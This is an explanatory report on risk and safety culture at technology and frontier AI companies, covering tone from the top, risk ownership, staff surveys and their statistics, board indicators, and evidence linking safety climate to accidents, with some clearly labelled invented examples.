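# Risk culture in technology companies: leadership signals, staff surveys and board oversight

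## What risk culture is and how companies try to shape it

Risk culture is an organisation's shared norms and habits for noticing, discussing and acting on risk. Every company has one, even if nobody there uses the term. It shows in small decisions, such as whether an engineer reports an odd test result the same day and whether the manager is willing to move the launch date. Nuclear operators have tried to shape these habits since the 1980s, and banks since the financial crisis of 2007–09. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, took up the subject much later. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now asks them to promote a healthy risk culture, but most have put little about it in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies, and 8 of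 them got 10% or less on risk culture. These scores cover only the written policies, and a company's actual habits may be better or worse.

Companies that set out to shape their risk culture mostly use four measures:

- Senior leaders signal how much risk matters through what they say, reward, fund and tolerate. The usual name for this, as staff perceive it, is tone from the top.
- The company runs a pulse survey, a short staff survey that it repeats at regular intervals so that changes show up.
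- The board of directors, or one of its committees, regularly reviews indicators of risk culture, such as the number of staff concerns that nobody has resolved.
- The company makes the manager whose work creates a risk responsible for that risk. This is risk ownership.

Whether any of this makes a company safer is a hard question, made harder by researchers who use the same words for different things.

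### Culture, climate and psychological safety

Regulators and researchers often use a 2009 definition from the Institute of International Finance, an association of banks, which described risk culture as the norms of behaviour that determine how well people in an organisation can identify, understand, openly discuss and act on its risks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial regulators of the large economies, used this wording in its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013). There is little agreement beyond this definition. Streicher, Bielefeld and Eller (2023) reviewed the literature in *The Risk Culture Framework* and judged the concept popular but ill-defined. They knew of only one relevant study that had tested whether the parts of a measure fit together as its designers intended, and it covered only finance.

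Culture is hard to assess partly because it has layers, and outsiders learn least from the layer that is easiest to inspect. Streicher and colleagues adapt a three-layer scheme by the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein. The surface layer is made up of behaviour and formal structures that anyone can see. The middle layer contains values and group norms that insiders could describe if asked. The deepest contains assumptions that insiders do not recognise as assumptions. For example, a hypothetical company might publish a policy that puts safety ahead of schedule, while its engineers know that nobody raises a new problem in launch week and take it for granted that a danger no one has yet seen is probably not real.

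Safety climate is what staff report in surveys about how much priority safety really gets at work. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, describe it as a snapshot of the underlying culture. They stress that it belongs to a group, so a team whose members all give different answers has no climate. They also stress relative priority. Nearly everyone agrees that safety is important, so it is more informative to ask what happens when safety conflicts with output. In practice, researchers often do not separate climate from culture. Griffin and Curcuruto note that many studies of "safety culture" used questionnaires that measure climate, and that earlier reviews had counted more than fifty different variables in climate questionnaires. Two surveys with the same name may therefore measure different things.

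Streicher and colleagues treat safety culture, the older term, as the form of risk culture concerned with safety. The two are largely the same at a company whose product can hurt people.

Psychological safety is a narrower concept, the belief within a team that raising a concern or admitting a mistake will not bring punishment. The term as researchers now use it comes from Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), a study of 51 teams in one manufacturing company. Teams that felt safer did more of what Edmondson calls learning behaviour, which was associated with better performance. Because this was a field study of a single firm, it shows that the three were linked there but cannot settle which caused which. Psych Safety's commentary of the same title stresses that psychological safety does not require a team to be close-knit or imply permissiveness, and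 that a close-knit team may suppress disagreement to keep the peace.

A company can have psychological safety without a good safety climate. A team may complain to its manager about rushed testing without fear, yet know that the company will put the schedule first. Its members would score high on psychological safety and low on safety climate. The opposite also happens when staff hide their own errors because they believe the company cares a great deal about safety.

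### Where the idea came from

Researchers were surveying staff about safety before they began to talk about culture. In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar wrote a 40-item questionnaire about safety at work and tested it in 20 industrial organisations in Israel. Workers in the same company tended to agree with one another, and companies with a better safety climate tended to have safety programmes that inspectors rated as more effective. Workers' views of their management were among the most important factors. The sample was small, and the study relied on inspectors' opinions of the programmes rather than injury counts. Still, Zohar had shown that a company's climate could be measured.

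The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert body of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. People in the industry quickly took up the term but meant different things by it, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). Safety culture is the set of characteristics and attitudes which ensures that, as an overriding priority, nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". A later version, on the IAEA's *Safety Culture* web page, widens this to protection and safety issues in general.

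The 1991 text already contains most of today's measures. In it, senior managers review safety regularly and cite it often, and safety is an important item at board meetings. The organisation writes down who is responsible for what, so that duties neither overlap nor leave gaps. Instead of a survey, the experts proposed talking to staff at various levels and asking, for example, whether people follow procedures even when a quicker method is available. They expected most managers to respond, "But this is what we do already", so they suggested looking for tangible evidence of attitudes, such as the number of pending work orders and how long safety systems are out of service.

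Banking came to the idea through its own disaster. The FSB counts weak risk culture as a root cause of the global financial crisis. That is a verdict reached in hindsight, and Streicher and colleagues complain that much writing on risk culture works backwards from failures in this way and predicts little. The FSB circulated draft guidance for bank supervisors in November 2013 and issued the final version in April 2014. It set out four indicators:

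- Tone from the top: the board and senior management set the core values, and their own behaviour has to match.
- Accountability: employees at all levels understand the company's approach to risk and know that they will answer for what they do.
- Communication and challenge: decision-making draws out a range of views, and people can question current practice.
- Incentives: pay and promotion support the risk behaviour that the company says it wants.

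The draft had called the third of these "effective challenge". The final text, as listed in Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB framework for assessing risk culture and progress report on enhanced supervision* (2014), added communication. The FSB warned supervisors against reading any indicator in isolation and declined to define a good culture. The aim was to intervene early. In the FSB (2014) press release, Julie Dickson, who headed the group responsible, spoke of stopping behavioural weaknesses before they take root. Ten years later, the European Central Bank (ECB) proposed nearly the same four headings in a draft guide, which Covington's *ECB publishes draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) summarises. The ECB has since decided to replace that draft with a report covering only good practices, due in early 2027.

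Tone from the top and accountability correspond directly to two of the four company measures, leaders' signals and risk ownership. The other two, surveys and board indicators, can show whether those are working. Incentives affect all four measures.

### The chain from leaders to staff and back

All four measures are based on the same theory of cause and effect. Leaders make choices that require a sacrifice, such as delaying a launch, and staff infer the company's priorities from them. Staff who notice a danger then report it, stop the work or raise the matter with someone more senior. Their reports and survey answers reach the board, which sees a pattern and acts. Staff see what happened to the problem and to the colleague who raised it, and adjust what they do next time.

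Efforts to shape culture can fail at any point, and often fail first in the middle of the hierarchy. The IAEA experts held that safety culture "flows down from actions by the senior management". Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found that company-wide climate was related to safety behaviour only through the climate in each work group. Groups within the same company also differed, in ways they traced to supervisors' discretion. A supervisor who shows impatience at each delay can undo a chief executive's regular praise of caution. The FSB therefore insists on "tone in the middle", and calls the right behaviour at the top necessary but far from sufficient.

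A company has to discipline gross negligence, but each time it does, it gives other employees a reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes. The IAEA experts call this a delicate balance and ask that sanctions never encourage people to conceal errors.

Information that staff volunteer may still not reach the top in a usable form, even when nobody lies. In *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, Arndorfer and Minto (2015) describe how the Swiss bank UBS built up large positions in American mortgage securities before the financial crisis. General reports watered the information down on its way up, so top management did not see the true exposure. The bank's internal auditors examined the trading desk and found weak controls, but then took months to finalise their report.

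The last step, reporting back from the board to staff, gets the least attention. If a board responds well but tells no one, the people who raised the matter conclude that nothing happened. The FSB asks boards to monitor how quickly management deals with issues that directors, supervisors and auditors have raised, which at least lets boards see delays. The IAEA experts go further and want managers to analyse significant events with the staff concerned.

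Each measure acts at a different point in this chain and depends on different conditions. Signals from leaders work only if staff see leaders make a real sacrifice, because anyone can repeat a slogan. A survey lets staff report bad news that their manager would filter out, but it depends on honest answers and on someone acting on the results. If nothing changes, staff take that as a signal too. Board indicators are useful only if the figures track the company's real condition and directors will overrule management when necessary. Risk ownership depends on the owner having both the power and a reason to act.

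*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies the study of technological disasters to AI, raises a more basic objection. It argues that the elements of a safety culture "are not deployable artifacts with predictable risk-reduction effects". On this view, culture determines which safety actions people regard as available and legitimate, but it does not carry them out. If that is right, a company cannot introduce a survey and expect a known reduction in risk. The chain is then best used to decide where to look for failures, and fixing one link may not fix the rest.

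### When is it worth speaking up? An illustration

The decision to speak is simple enough to put into numbers. What follows is an illustration, with invented figures, and reports no study.

Suppose an employee at an AI company suspects that colleagues ran a safety test on the wrong version of a model. The employee speaks up if

chance of action × value of a fix > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation.

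Suppose a fix is worth 100 points to the employee and retaliation, such as a stalled career, would take away 200. At the start, the employee believes there is a 5% chance the company will act and a 10% chance someone will retaliate.

| Situation | Expected gain | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 5% action, 10% retaliation | 5 | 20 | Silence |
| Better protection: retaliation falls to 5% | 5 | 10 | Silence |
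| Much better protection: retaliation falls to 2% | 5 | 4 | Speaks, narrowly |
| Visible response: action rises to 30%, retaliation stays at 10% | 30 | 20 | Speaks |

In this example, halving the risk of retaliation is not enough to get the employee to speak up. The company would have to cut the risk by more than three quarters, to below 2.5%. A believable record of acting on reports would be enough without any extra protection. The difference is larger if speaking up also takes effort. If the hours of writing and the awkward meeting count as a loss of 6 points, the employee stays silent even with perfect protection, because the gain is only 5. With a believable record of acting on reports, the employee still speaks up, because the gain of 30 exceeds the total loss of 26.

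The result can just as easily be the reverse. If a company acts on half of all reports but the chance of retaliation is 30%, the expected gain from reporting is 50 and the expected loss is 60, and staff lack protection from retaliation. A company therefore needs to know whether its staff stay silent because they doubt it will act or because they fear retaliation. These beliefs may not match what the company does, since a firm that fixes 30% of reported problems without telling its staff may leave them thinking the figure is 5%.

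The inequality also leaves out several factors. People speak up out of duty or anger. When several colleagues have seen the same fault, each may wait for another to take the risk of reporting it. Where the harm would fall mainly on strangers, as with a dangerous product, the value of a fix to an employee depends on how much they care about those strangers.

### Who owns the risk

The usual scheme for deciding who acts on the report comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. It divides duties among three "lines", and the current version is called the Three Lines Model (IIA, 2020). The first line consists of the people who do the work, whom the original version called the risk owners, according to Compliance Week's *IIA’s ‘Three Lines of Defense’ updated to stress collaboration*. The second consists of specialists in risk, security or compliance who support and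 challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks everyone else and answers to the board.

The IIA insists that the people who run the work remain responsible for managing its risks, even when specialists are involved. This makes sense because the people closest to a process know where it is weak and can catch a fault early, as Arndorfer and Minto point out. They also control the staff and the timetable. A manager who could hand the risk to another department would soon treat safety as that department's problem.

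The manager responsible for a risk is usually responsible for the deadline too. Suppose a manager has promised a new AI model by the end of the quarter and is also answerable for the risk that it will help criminals break into computer networks. Nine days before launch, a worrying test result comes in. A delay would certainly and immediately hurt the manager, while the harm from launching is uncertain, may be months away and would fall mostly on people the manager will never meet. Even a well-meaning manager could start to see the result as a fluke. Arndorfer and Minto list this conflict first among the weaknesses of the three lines of defence in banks, where management had based pay mainly on financial results and much less on control.

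The other lines exist to correct for this, but each has its own weakness. Specialists who challenge the business still belong to management, and the IIA says they are never fully independent of it, whatever their reporting lines. They may also know less and earn less than the people they question. At the French bank Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised positions for more than a year. According to Arndorfer and Minto, the control departments opened several inquiries, but Kerviel gave untruthful answers and nobody pressed hard enough. For *Blurred lines*, Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor interviewed 19 people in financial services, nine in front-line roles and ten in control roles, and found that the division between the two was often unclear in practice. Many on the front line said they had managed risk in much the same way before the arrangement had a name.

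Internal audit has the strongest claim to independence. In the IIA's model, the board hires and fires the chief auditor and can meet them without managers present, and auditors do not vouch for work they recently ran. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies the model to AI companies and describes auditors as people who "supervise the supervisors", for instance by bringing in an outside red team to check whether the business and its specialists missed anything. It advises large technology companies to teach their existing auditors about AI, and research laboratories, which already understand AI, to appoint auditors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) makes a fuller case for internal audit, but notes that it slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that it helps only if auditors can recognise bad practices, which is hard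 in such a new field.

### Why strong rewards can crowd out care

Economics has a well-known explanation for the pull of the deadline, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out in a 1991 mathematical analysis of employees who have more than one task. Suppose an engineer divides the week between shipping features, which are easy to count, and looking for hidden dangers, which is hard to measure. The engineer takes some pride in both and, on a flat salary, does a fair amount of each. If the company then offers a large bonus for every feature shipped, the engineer spends more time on features and less on looking for dangers, even though the company never asked for less care and the engineer still values it.

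If a bonus for output leads staff to neglect care, a company can add a bonus for care, but this works only if it can measure care well. Otherwise it would be paying for luck or paperwork, and its remaining option is to weaken the bonus for output. Holmström and Milgrom showed that in some cases the best bonus is none at all. Their argument assumes that output and care compete for the same time and attention. Where careful work also speeds up delivery, for example by preventing rework, a bonus for delivery can increase both output and care.

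They also concluded that employers do better to give easily measured tasks to some people and hard-to-measure tasks to others. This is hard to reconcile with risk ownership, which deliberately gives both kinds of task to the same manager. But it is a reason to have separate risk specialists, whose pay need not depend on the launch date.

Practical advice had been moving in the same direction. The IAEA experts wrote in 1991 that a nuclear plant should not base incentives on production alone. Arndorfer and Minto suggest that bonuses should be a small part of traders' pay and should go only to traders who have met a mandatory control objective. The small bonus follows directly from the theory. The control objective is less reliable, because it works only as well as someone can check whether it has been met. A board that ties managers' pay to their teams' survey scores has the same problem. A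 manager can raise the score by fixing what worries the team, but it takes much less effort to let the team know which answers would be welcome.

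## How staff surveys and board indicators measure risk culture

A survey's design affects how easily a manager can steer a team's answers. Staff usually read statements about their workplace and mark how strongly they agree with each. Writing the statements is quick, but checking whether the answers mean what the company thinks they mean takes far longer. After the financial crisis, consulting firms produced many risk culture questionnaires for banks, but Sheedy and Griffin (2014) remarked in *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* that supporting research appeared to be lacking. Two surveys that do have published research behind them, one for banks and one for hospitals, show what this checking involves.

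### A bank survey and a hospital survey

Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney built a risk culture scale for financial companies. Staff rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The statements form four factors, which are clusters of questions that a person tends to answer in a similar way. Sheedy, Garcia and Jepsen (2020), in *The Role of Risk Climate and Ethical Self-interest Climate*, used a version with 18 statements:

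| Factor | What it captures | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance (6 statements) | Leaders ignore, play down or excuse problems and rule-breaking | "senior leaders don't want to hear about bad news" |
| Valued (4) | Risk management has real standing in the company | "risk managers have authority and status in this organisation" |
| Proactive (5) | People look for problems and deal with them early | "for us, analysing risk events is very useful" |
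| Manager (3) | The immediate manager sets a good example | My manager is an excellent role model in managing risk |

A high score is bad news on avoidance and good news on the other factors.

Sheedy and Griffin gave an earlier version, with 22 culture questions, to staff at three large banks and collected 10,730 responses from 113 business units. The banks' average scores were similar, but scores varied widely between units in the same bank, and a single score for each bank would have hidden most of that variation. The share of staff with a favourable view on avoidance ranged from 28% to 90% across units.

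The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, released the hospital survey in 2004 and revised it in 2019. The current version has 32 statements in 10 groups, covering topics such as how the unit treats people who make mistakes and whether supervisors act on safety concerns. Staff answer most of them on a five-point scale and can also choose "does not apply or don't know". In two further questions, they give an overall safety rating and the number of incidents they have reported in the past year.

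In *Advancing the Measurement of Patient Safety Culture*, Sorra, Zebrak and colleagues describe how they tested whether the revised survey measures what it should. They interviewed 56 hospital workers to learn how people understood the draft statements, then ran the survey in 25 hospitals, where 4,345 people responded. They also checked whether each person gave similar answers to statements about the same topic. The usual statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, with 0.70 as the pass mark. Nine of the ten groups of statements passed. The group on staffing and work pace scored 0.67, but the designers kept it because they thought the topic was too important to drop.

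In an earlier trial in 44 hospitals, researchers randomly gave staff in the same units either the old survey or a draft of the new one. Scores on the draft were 17 percentage points higher on average. Since the hospitals were the same, the difference came from the questionnaire, and the researchers revised it. A company that rewrites its questions from one year to the next can raise its scores by that much without changing anything else.

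The final trial gives smaller examples of the same problem. When the statement was that the unit focuses on learning rather than blaming individuals, 69% of staff gave the favourable answer, but only 53% did when it was that someone gets the blame after an error. While 83% agreed that staff speak up about things that may harm patient care, only 71% agreed that they do so when the person acting unsafely has more authority. In each pair, the more specific statement is closer to what a board needs to know, and it drew less favourable answers.

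Even a survey that passes these tests can mislead. Sheedy and colleagues surveyed staff at three Australian pension funds and asked whether they would misrepresent the truth to make their organisation look good. Where staff saw their workplace as selfish, those who gave higher scores on "valued" tended to be more willing to do so, the reverse of what the factor should predict. The researchers suspect that employees find it hard to separate the values a company professes from the values it holds. Avoidance was the only factor associated with willingness to mislead in the expected direction at all three funds. A board with room for only a few questions should probably ask how leaders treat bad news before it asks whether the company values risk management. These comparisons are only between survey answers, so they don't show whether better scores go with fewer accidents.

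### When individual answers describe a group

Since climate belongs to a group, researchers check whether a unit's average describes anything its members share. One check, the within-group agreement index, compares the spread of a unit's answers with the spread that random answering would produce:

agreement = 1 − (variance of the unit's answers ÷ variance of random answers)

The agreement index compares the variance of a unit's answers with the variance expected from random answers, which is about 2.92 on a six-point scale. If five people in a unit of ten answer 3 and the other five answer 4, the average is 3.5 and the index is 0.90. If five answer 2 and five answer 5, the average is still 3.5, but the index falls to 0.14 because the unit is split into two groups, neither of which is close to the average.

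Researchers conventionally treat an index value above 0.70 as agreement. Sheedy and Griffin calculated the index for each factor in each unit and found agreement in about 95% of cases. They concluded that most units have their own risk culture, good or bad.

That pass mark is easier to reach than it looks. Based on the spread of scores the report gives for each bank, a whole bank of at least 30,000 employees, treated as a single unit, would have an agreement score between 0.68 and 0.82. This check is rough because it applies the formula for single questions to averages of several, but it suggests that much of the agreement comes from a general tendency to give fairly favourable answers, which people share even if they have never met.

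The intraclass correlation is the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups rather than between people in the same group. If it is zero, knowing someone's unit doesn't help predict their answers. Sorra and Dyer (2010), in *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture*, calculated it for 50,513 staff in 331 hospitals who had taken the original survey. On average, units accounted for 10% of the variation and hospitals for 5%. The unit therefore mattered more than the hospital, but colleagues in the same unit still disagreed a great deal.

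A correlation of 0.10 sounds too small to be useful. Averaging rescues it, because individual differences cancel out as more people answer while whatever they share remains. The standard formula for the reliability of a unit's average, where n is the number of answers and ICC the intraclass correlation, is

reliability = n × ICC ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ICC).

With an ICC of 0.10, averaging five answers gives a reliability of 0.36, ten give 0.53, and it takes 21 to reach the usual 0.70. A ranking of five-person teams would therefore mostly reflect the personalities of their members. If all 20 members of a safety team answer, their average is exactly what the team thinks that week, but it is uncertain whether that average would stay the same if the members changed.

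Surveying only a few units also makes a company-wide figure less precise than the number of answers suggests, because people in the same unit tend to answer alike. Sorra and Dyer express this as a design effect, 1 + (average group size − 1) × ICC, which averaged 3.1 for hospital units. A survey of a few complete units of that size would need roughly three times as many people as a random sample to be equally precise.

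### A worked example: 240 answers from 400 people

The EU's Code of Practice expects AI developers to use anonymous surveys to learn whether staff feel safe raising concerns. In an invented example, a company asks its 400 staff this question. Of the 240 who answer, 180 say yes, so the company reports 75%.

If the 240 were a random draw from the staff, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 240) × √(160 ÷ 399) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

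The last factor reduces the margin of error because the company has already heard from most of its people. The range of about 71.5% to 78.5% is less reliable than it looks because the 240 respondents chose to answer and were not drawn at random. The other 160 may have kept quiet because they do not feel safe.

| Share of the 160 silent staff who feel safe | True figure for the company |
|---|---|
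| None | 45% |
| Half | 65% |
| Three quarters, like those who answered | 75% |
| All | 85% |

The gap between the extremes always equals the share of staff who did not answer, here 40 percentage points. Neither extreme is likely, but the 240 answers do not rule either out.

Response rates in real surveys are often below 60%. They were 21%, 40% and 41% at the three banks, and 74%, 50% and 14% at the three pension funds. The fund with the 14% rate also had the worst average on all four factors. Sheedy and colleagues attribute the differences among the funds to how actively management had promoted the survey. Managers who neglect the survey may well neglect other things too, though three funds are too few to show a pattern.

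The company can narrow the gap without persuading everyone to answer. Suppose an outside firm picks 40 of the 160 non-respondents at random, contacts them personally and gets an answer from all of them. If 20 feel safe, the best estimate is 50% for the non-respondents and 65% for the whole company, give or take about 5 points. This reduces the gap from 40 points to about 11, and the new estimate is 10 points below the headline figure. The method works only if nearly all of the 40 agree to talk and tell the truth, so the caller must be someone they trust. The firm also needs a list of who has not answered, which a fully anonymous survey cannot provide.

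The average can also hide a sharp fall in one team. Suppose all 20 of the company's safety staff answered, and 16 of them felt safe. A year later only 6 do, while everyone else's answers are unchanged. The safety team's figure has fallen from 80% to 30%, but the company's has fallen only from 75% (180 of 240) to about 71% (170 of 240). The margin of error on a change between two independent surveys of this size is nearly 5 points, so a director who saw only the total could reasonably put the drop down to chance and miss the most important result in the survey.

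### Getting honest answers

Staff worry that someone will trace their answers. Sorra, Yount and colleagues (2019) warn in their hospital survey guide, *AHRQ Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture Version 2.0*, that some people will cross out the code that identifies their hospital on a paper form. They distinguish a confidential survey, where the administrators can link answers to names but promise not to release them, from an anonymous one, where no link exists. Anonymity makes people more comfortable, but the company cannot tell who hasn't answered, so it has to send reminders to everyone.

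The guide suggests an outside vendor as one way to reassure staff. The Macquarie researchers went further and had responses sent straight from an online platform to the university. The banks also told employees that their employer would receive only aggregated results. Even so, senior staff rated the culture significantly better than junior staff did. Sheedy and Griffin think the most likely explanation is that people hide bad news from their superiors. If so, executives who find the results too gloomy may have a distorted view themselves.

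Companies also protect identities by not reporting results for small groups, often setting a minimum of five or ten answers. Sorra and Dyer left out units with fewer than three respondents when they analysed the hospital data, though for statistical reasons. A minimum does not help if people can work out the missing figure by subtraction. Suppose a department of 24 reports 18 favourable answers, and three of its teams, with 20 members in total, report 17. The fourth team, with four members, is too small to report, but subtraction shows that only one of them answered favourably. The company has to withhold a second team's result as well, or merge the small team with a neighbour. Merging a small safety team's results with another team's hides the views the company wanted to learn, so it may be better to have someone independent interview the team and report to the board.

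Some people give flattering answers even in anonymous surveys, so the pension fund survey included six statements designed to identify respondents who describe themselves too favourably. At all three funds, people who scored high on these statements also reported less avoidance in the company. The researchers used the scores to adjust their results. Six extra questions fit in a twenty-minute research survey but would make a monthly pulse survey too long.

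An easier precaution is to mix favourable and unfavourable statements, so that a person who agrees with everything does not get a perfect score. However, the hospital survey's designers cut the number of negatively worded statements because people found them harder to understand and the results harder to interpret.

Survey fatigue sets in when a company asks too many questions or surveys staff too often, and people stop answering or click through without reading. The hospital guide recommends weekly reminders, time to answer during working hours and perhaps a prize draw or a lunch for units where at least 75% respond. This advice is based on experience, and the guide does not test one remedy against another. The lunch also gives colleagues a reason to press each other to respond, which does more for the response rate than for candour.

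Large organisations can avoid survey fatigue by asking fewer people. According to the guide, a hospital with 4,000 or more staff needs to survey only 750 of them, while one with 500 or fewer should survey everyone. By that rule, the company of 400 would survey everyone. If it instead surveyed a different quarter of its staff every three months and 60 out of 100 answered, the margin of error on a 75% result would grow from 3.5 points to about 10. Only about five of the 20 safety staff would receive the survey each time.

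### What a short survey loses

CMS, the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, now asks US hospitals each year which of 25 safety practices they follow. One is a survey of safety culture across the whole hospital, either every year or every two years with pulse surveys of selected units in between. A pulse survey typically has 5 to 15 questions, according to CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions For Patient Safety Structural Measure* (2026). Only the full survey has to be validated. Walking around the wards to talk about safety does not count as a pulse survey.

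AHRQ's *SOPS® Hospital Survey* advises hospitals that want a shorter survey to choose a few topics and keep all the statements within each, in their original order. The results then remain comparable with the full survey and with AHRQ's database of other hospitals. The hospital learns nothing about the topics it drops, but the quality of the remaining measures is preserved. AHRQ offers this as guidance, not as an experimental finding, and direct comparisons of short, frequent surveys with long ones are hard to find.

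The published reliability figures can be used to estimate how reliable a scale would be with fewer questions, using a standard formula that assumes all the questions are equally good. At the first pension fund, the six avoidance statements had an alpha of 0.84. Three of them would give about 0.72, and one alone about 0.47, far below the pass mark. The three statements about the immediate manager had an alpha of 0.91, and one alone would still give about 0.77. A company can therefore ask a single question about managers and lose little, but it needs several to measure avoidance, which covers a wider range of behaviour. Sheedy and Griffin report that some firms have tried to measure every dimension with one question each.

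Random errors in individual answers average out in a large group, so a one-question pulse survey of 240 people can track the company's average well enough. It is much less reliable in a team of eight, and in any group it covers only one aspect of the topic.

Choosing questions by reliability alone would also be a mistake. In the hospital survey, the three statements about management support have a reliability (alpha) of 0.77. Dropping the statement that management seems interested in safety only after something has gone wrong would raise alpha to 0.80. The designers kept that statement because of what it covers, and it is probably the most revealing of the three.

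Frequent surveys also produce false alarms. A company that tracks ten units every quarter makes 40 comparisons a year. If it flags any change that would happen by chance only 5% of the time, it should expect about two flags a year even when nothing has changed. Managers who have to explain these random changes to the board soon start dismissing real ones too. A sensible rule is to wait for a second reading before drawing conclusions, unless the drop is very large or the team is responsible for the most dangerous work.

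### A model board report

Survey answers are opinions, so a board needs to see them next to records of what people did. The table shows a one-page quarterly report for the 400-person company, again with invented figures. In it, an "exception" is permission to depart from a safety rule, for instance to launch a product before a test is complete.

| Indicator | Example entry | What it can reveal | How people can game it |
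|---|---|---|---|
| Survey results by unit | Company 71%; safety team 30%, down from 80% | A collapse in one team that the average hides | Merge the team into a larger unit, or reword the question |
| Response rate by unit | Company 60%; lowest unit 35% | Fear, or a belief that answering is pointless | Have staff answer while the manager is in the room |
| Concerns raised and closed | 24 raised, 20 closed | Whether staff speak up and anyone responds | Settle matters informally, or close them without a fix |
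| Time to close | Median 9 days; oldest open concern 210 days | Hard problems that nobody wants to tackle | Close the easy ones quickly and leave the rest |
| Overdue safety actions | 7, of which 3 are high-risk | Promises that lost out to deadlines | Move the due date |
| Exceptions granted | 5, of which 4 came in the week before a launch | Rules that give way under pressure | Loosen the rule so that nobody needs an exception |
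| Departures from safety teams | 4 of 20 people in 12 months | Lost confidence among those who know the risks best | Record leavers as transfers |

The number of concerns raised is the hardest of these indicators to interpret. A rise may mean that the company has become more dangerous or that its staff have become more willing to speak up. Hospital data are little help in telling the two apart. Sorra and Dyer found that the number of incidents staff had reported in the past year was almost unrelated to any part of safety culture, and Sorra and colleagues found no significant link in the revised survey either. A board should therefore never set a target to raise or lower the number of concerns. It is still worth asking why a unit that used to raise several concerns suddenly raises none.

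A different measure, how often staff think their colleagues report mistakes, did correlate with culture. Across hospitals, its correlation was 0.65 with whether staff hear about errors and the changes that follow, but only 0.42 with whether they believe the hospital will hold mistakes against them. These correlations cannot show causation, but they fit the earlier illustration, in which a visible response mattered more than protection. They are also a reason to report on closure, and to ask the person who raised a concern whether it was resolved before anyone marks it as closed.

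Time to close is misleading when it covers only closed cases. The median of nine days in the table covers the 20 problems that the company solved and leaves out the four that it did not. A team could improve this figure by leaving difficult concerns open. The age of the oldest open concern is much harder to disguise. Teams can also make fewer actions appear overdue by moving the due dates, and counting from the original due date prevents this. For exceptions, the useful details are who granted them and when. A count of zero may mean that people follow the rules or that they have stopped asking for exceptions.

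Few people leave any one team in a year, so a team's departure rate can rise by chance. If 10% of staff leave in a normal year, a team of 20 will lose four or more people in about 13% of years. Four departures are still a reason to ask why people left, and their reasons are more useful to a board than the rate. Leavers may be franker with someone outside their own reporting line. People who have moved elsewhere in the company should get the same questions.

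Tying managers' pay to any of these figures carries the same danger as tying it to survey scores. CMS has reduced some of the pressure by giving hospitals credit for submitting their answers, whatever they are, and imposing no financial penalty for a low score. But it publishes each hospital's total out of five, and a hospital earns each point only by answering yes to all five statements in a category. Since hospitals assess themselves, they still have an incentive to answer yes too generously. The score also shows only that certain practices exist. A hospital can earn the culture point by running a survey, even if the results are terrible, as long as it meets the category's other four requirements.

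The same scheme has firmer rules for getting information to the board. CDC's *57.133 Patient Safety Attestation*, the form on which hospitals submit their answers, includes a commitment to share survey results with the board and staff and to use them to make changes in individual units. CMS (2025) also calls for safety to take up at least 20% of the board's regular agenda. Senior executives and designated board members must hear of a confirmed serious incident within three business days, even if the investigation has barely begun. A company that adopted this deadline would give its managers less time to play down an incident before reporting it.

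Directors can also check the report themselves. Each quarter, one of them could pick three closed concerns at random and ask the people who raised them, if they gave their names, what happened next. If two of the three say the problem remains, the 20 closures in the table need another look.

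## Whether survey scores go with fewer accidents

To test whether survey scores go with fewer accidents, researchers have to compare the scores with events outside the questionnaire, which reliability tests do not do. They have made this comparison mostly in factories, mines and other workplaces where people get hurt. On average, groups with better safety climate scores have fewer accidents, but the link is modest, and it is hard to tell how much of it arises because a good climate prevents accidents.

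### What the pooled studies found

In 2009 the psychologist Michael Christian and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 90 studies of workplace safety, in settings from steel mills to veterinary practices. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and gives the larger ones more weight. They expressed each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that better climate scores go with fewer accidents.

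The link was weak for individual workers. Across 27 samples with more than 27,000 people, a worker's own view of the safety climate had a correlation of −0.14 with that worker's accidents. For groups, the correlation was −0.39, across 13 samples with 421 groups. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because most workers have no accidents in a given year, whatever their view of the safety climate, while a group has enough accidents for its record to differ from those of other groups. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) accept in *Safety Climate and Injuries* that this may contribute, but they put more weight on how shared beliefs affect everyone's behavior in the group.

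Suppose a company ranks its 100 sites by climate score and divides them into a better and a worse half. If the correlation between scores and accidents is −0.39 and both measures follow a bell curve, about 31 of the 50 better sites will have fewer accidents than the typical site, and so will about 19 of the 50 worse ones. At −0.14, the numbers are 27 and 23. Even at −0.39, many sites with good scores have bad records. A board could use the scores to decide which sites to inspect first, but not to declare any one of them safe. A company's own correlations would also look a little weaker, because the researchers adjusted theirs upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires.

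Climate correlated much more strongly with how safely people said they worked, at about 0.5 for both individuals and groups. The correlation was slightly stronger for voluntary acts, such as helping a colleague or raising a concern, than for following the rules. However, in 30 of the 31 samples of individuals, workers described their own behaviour. Someone in a good mood may rate both the company and themselves generously, and that alone would produce a correlation.

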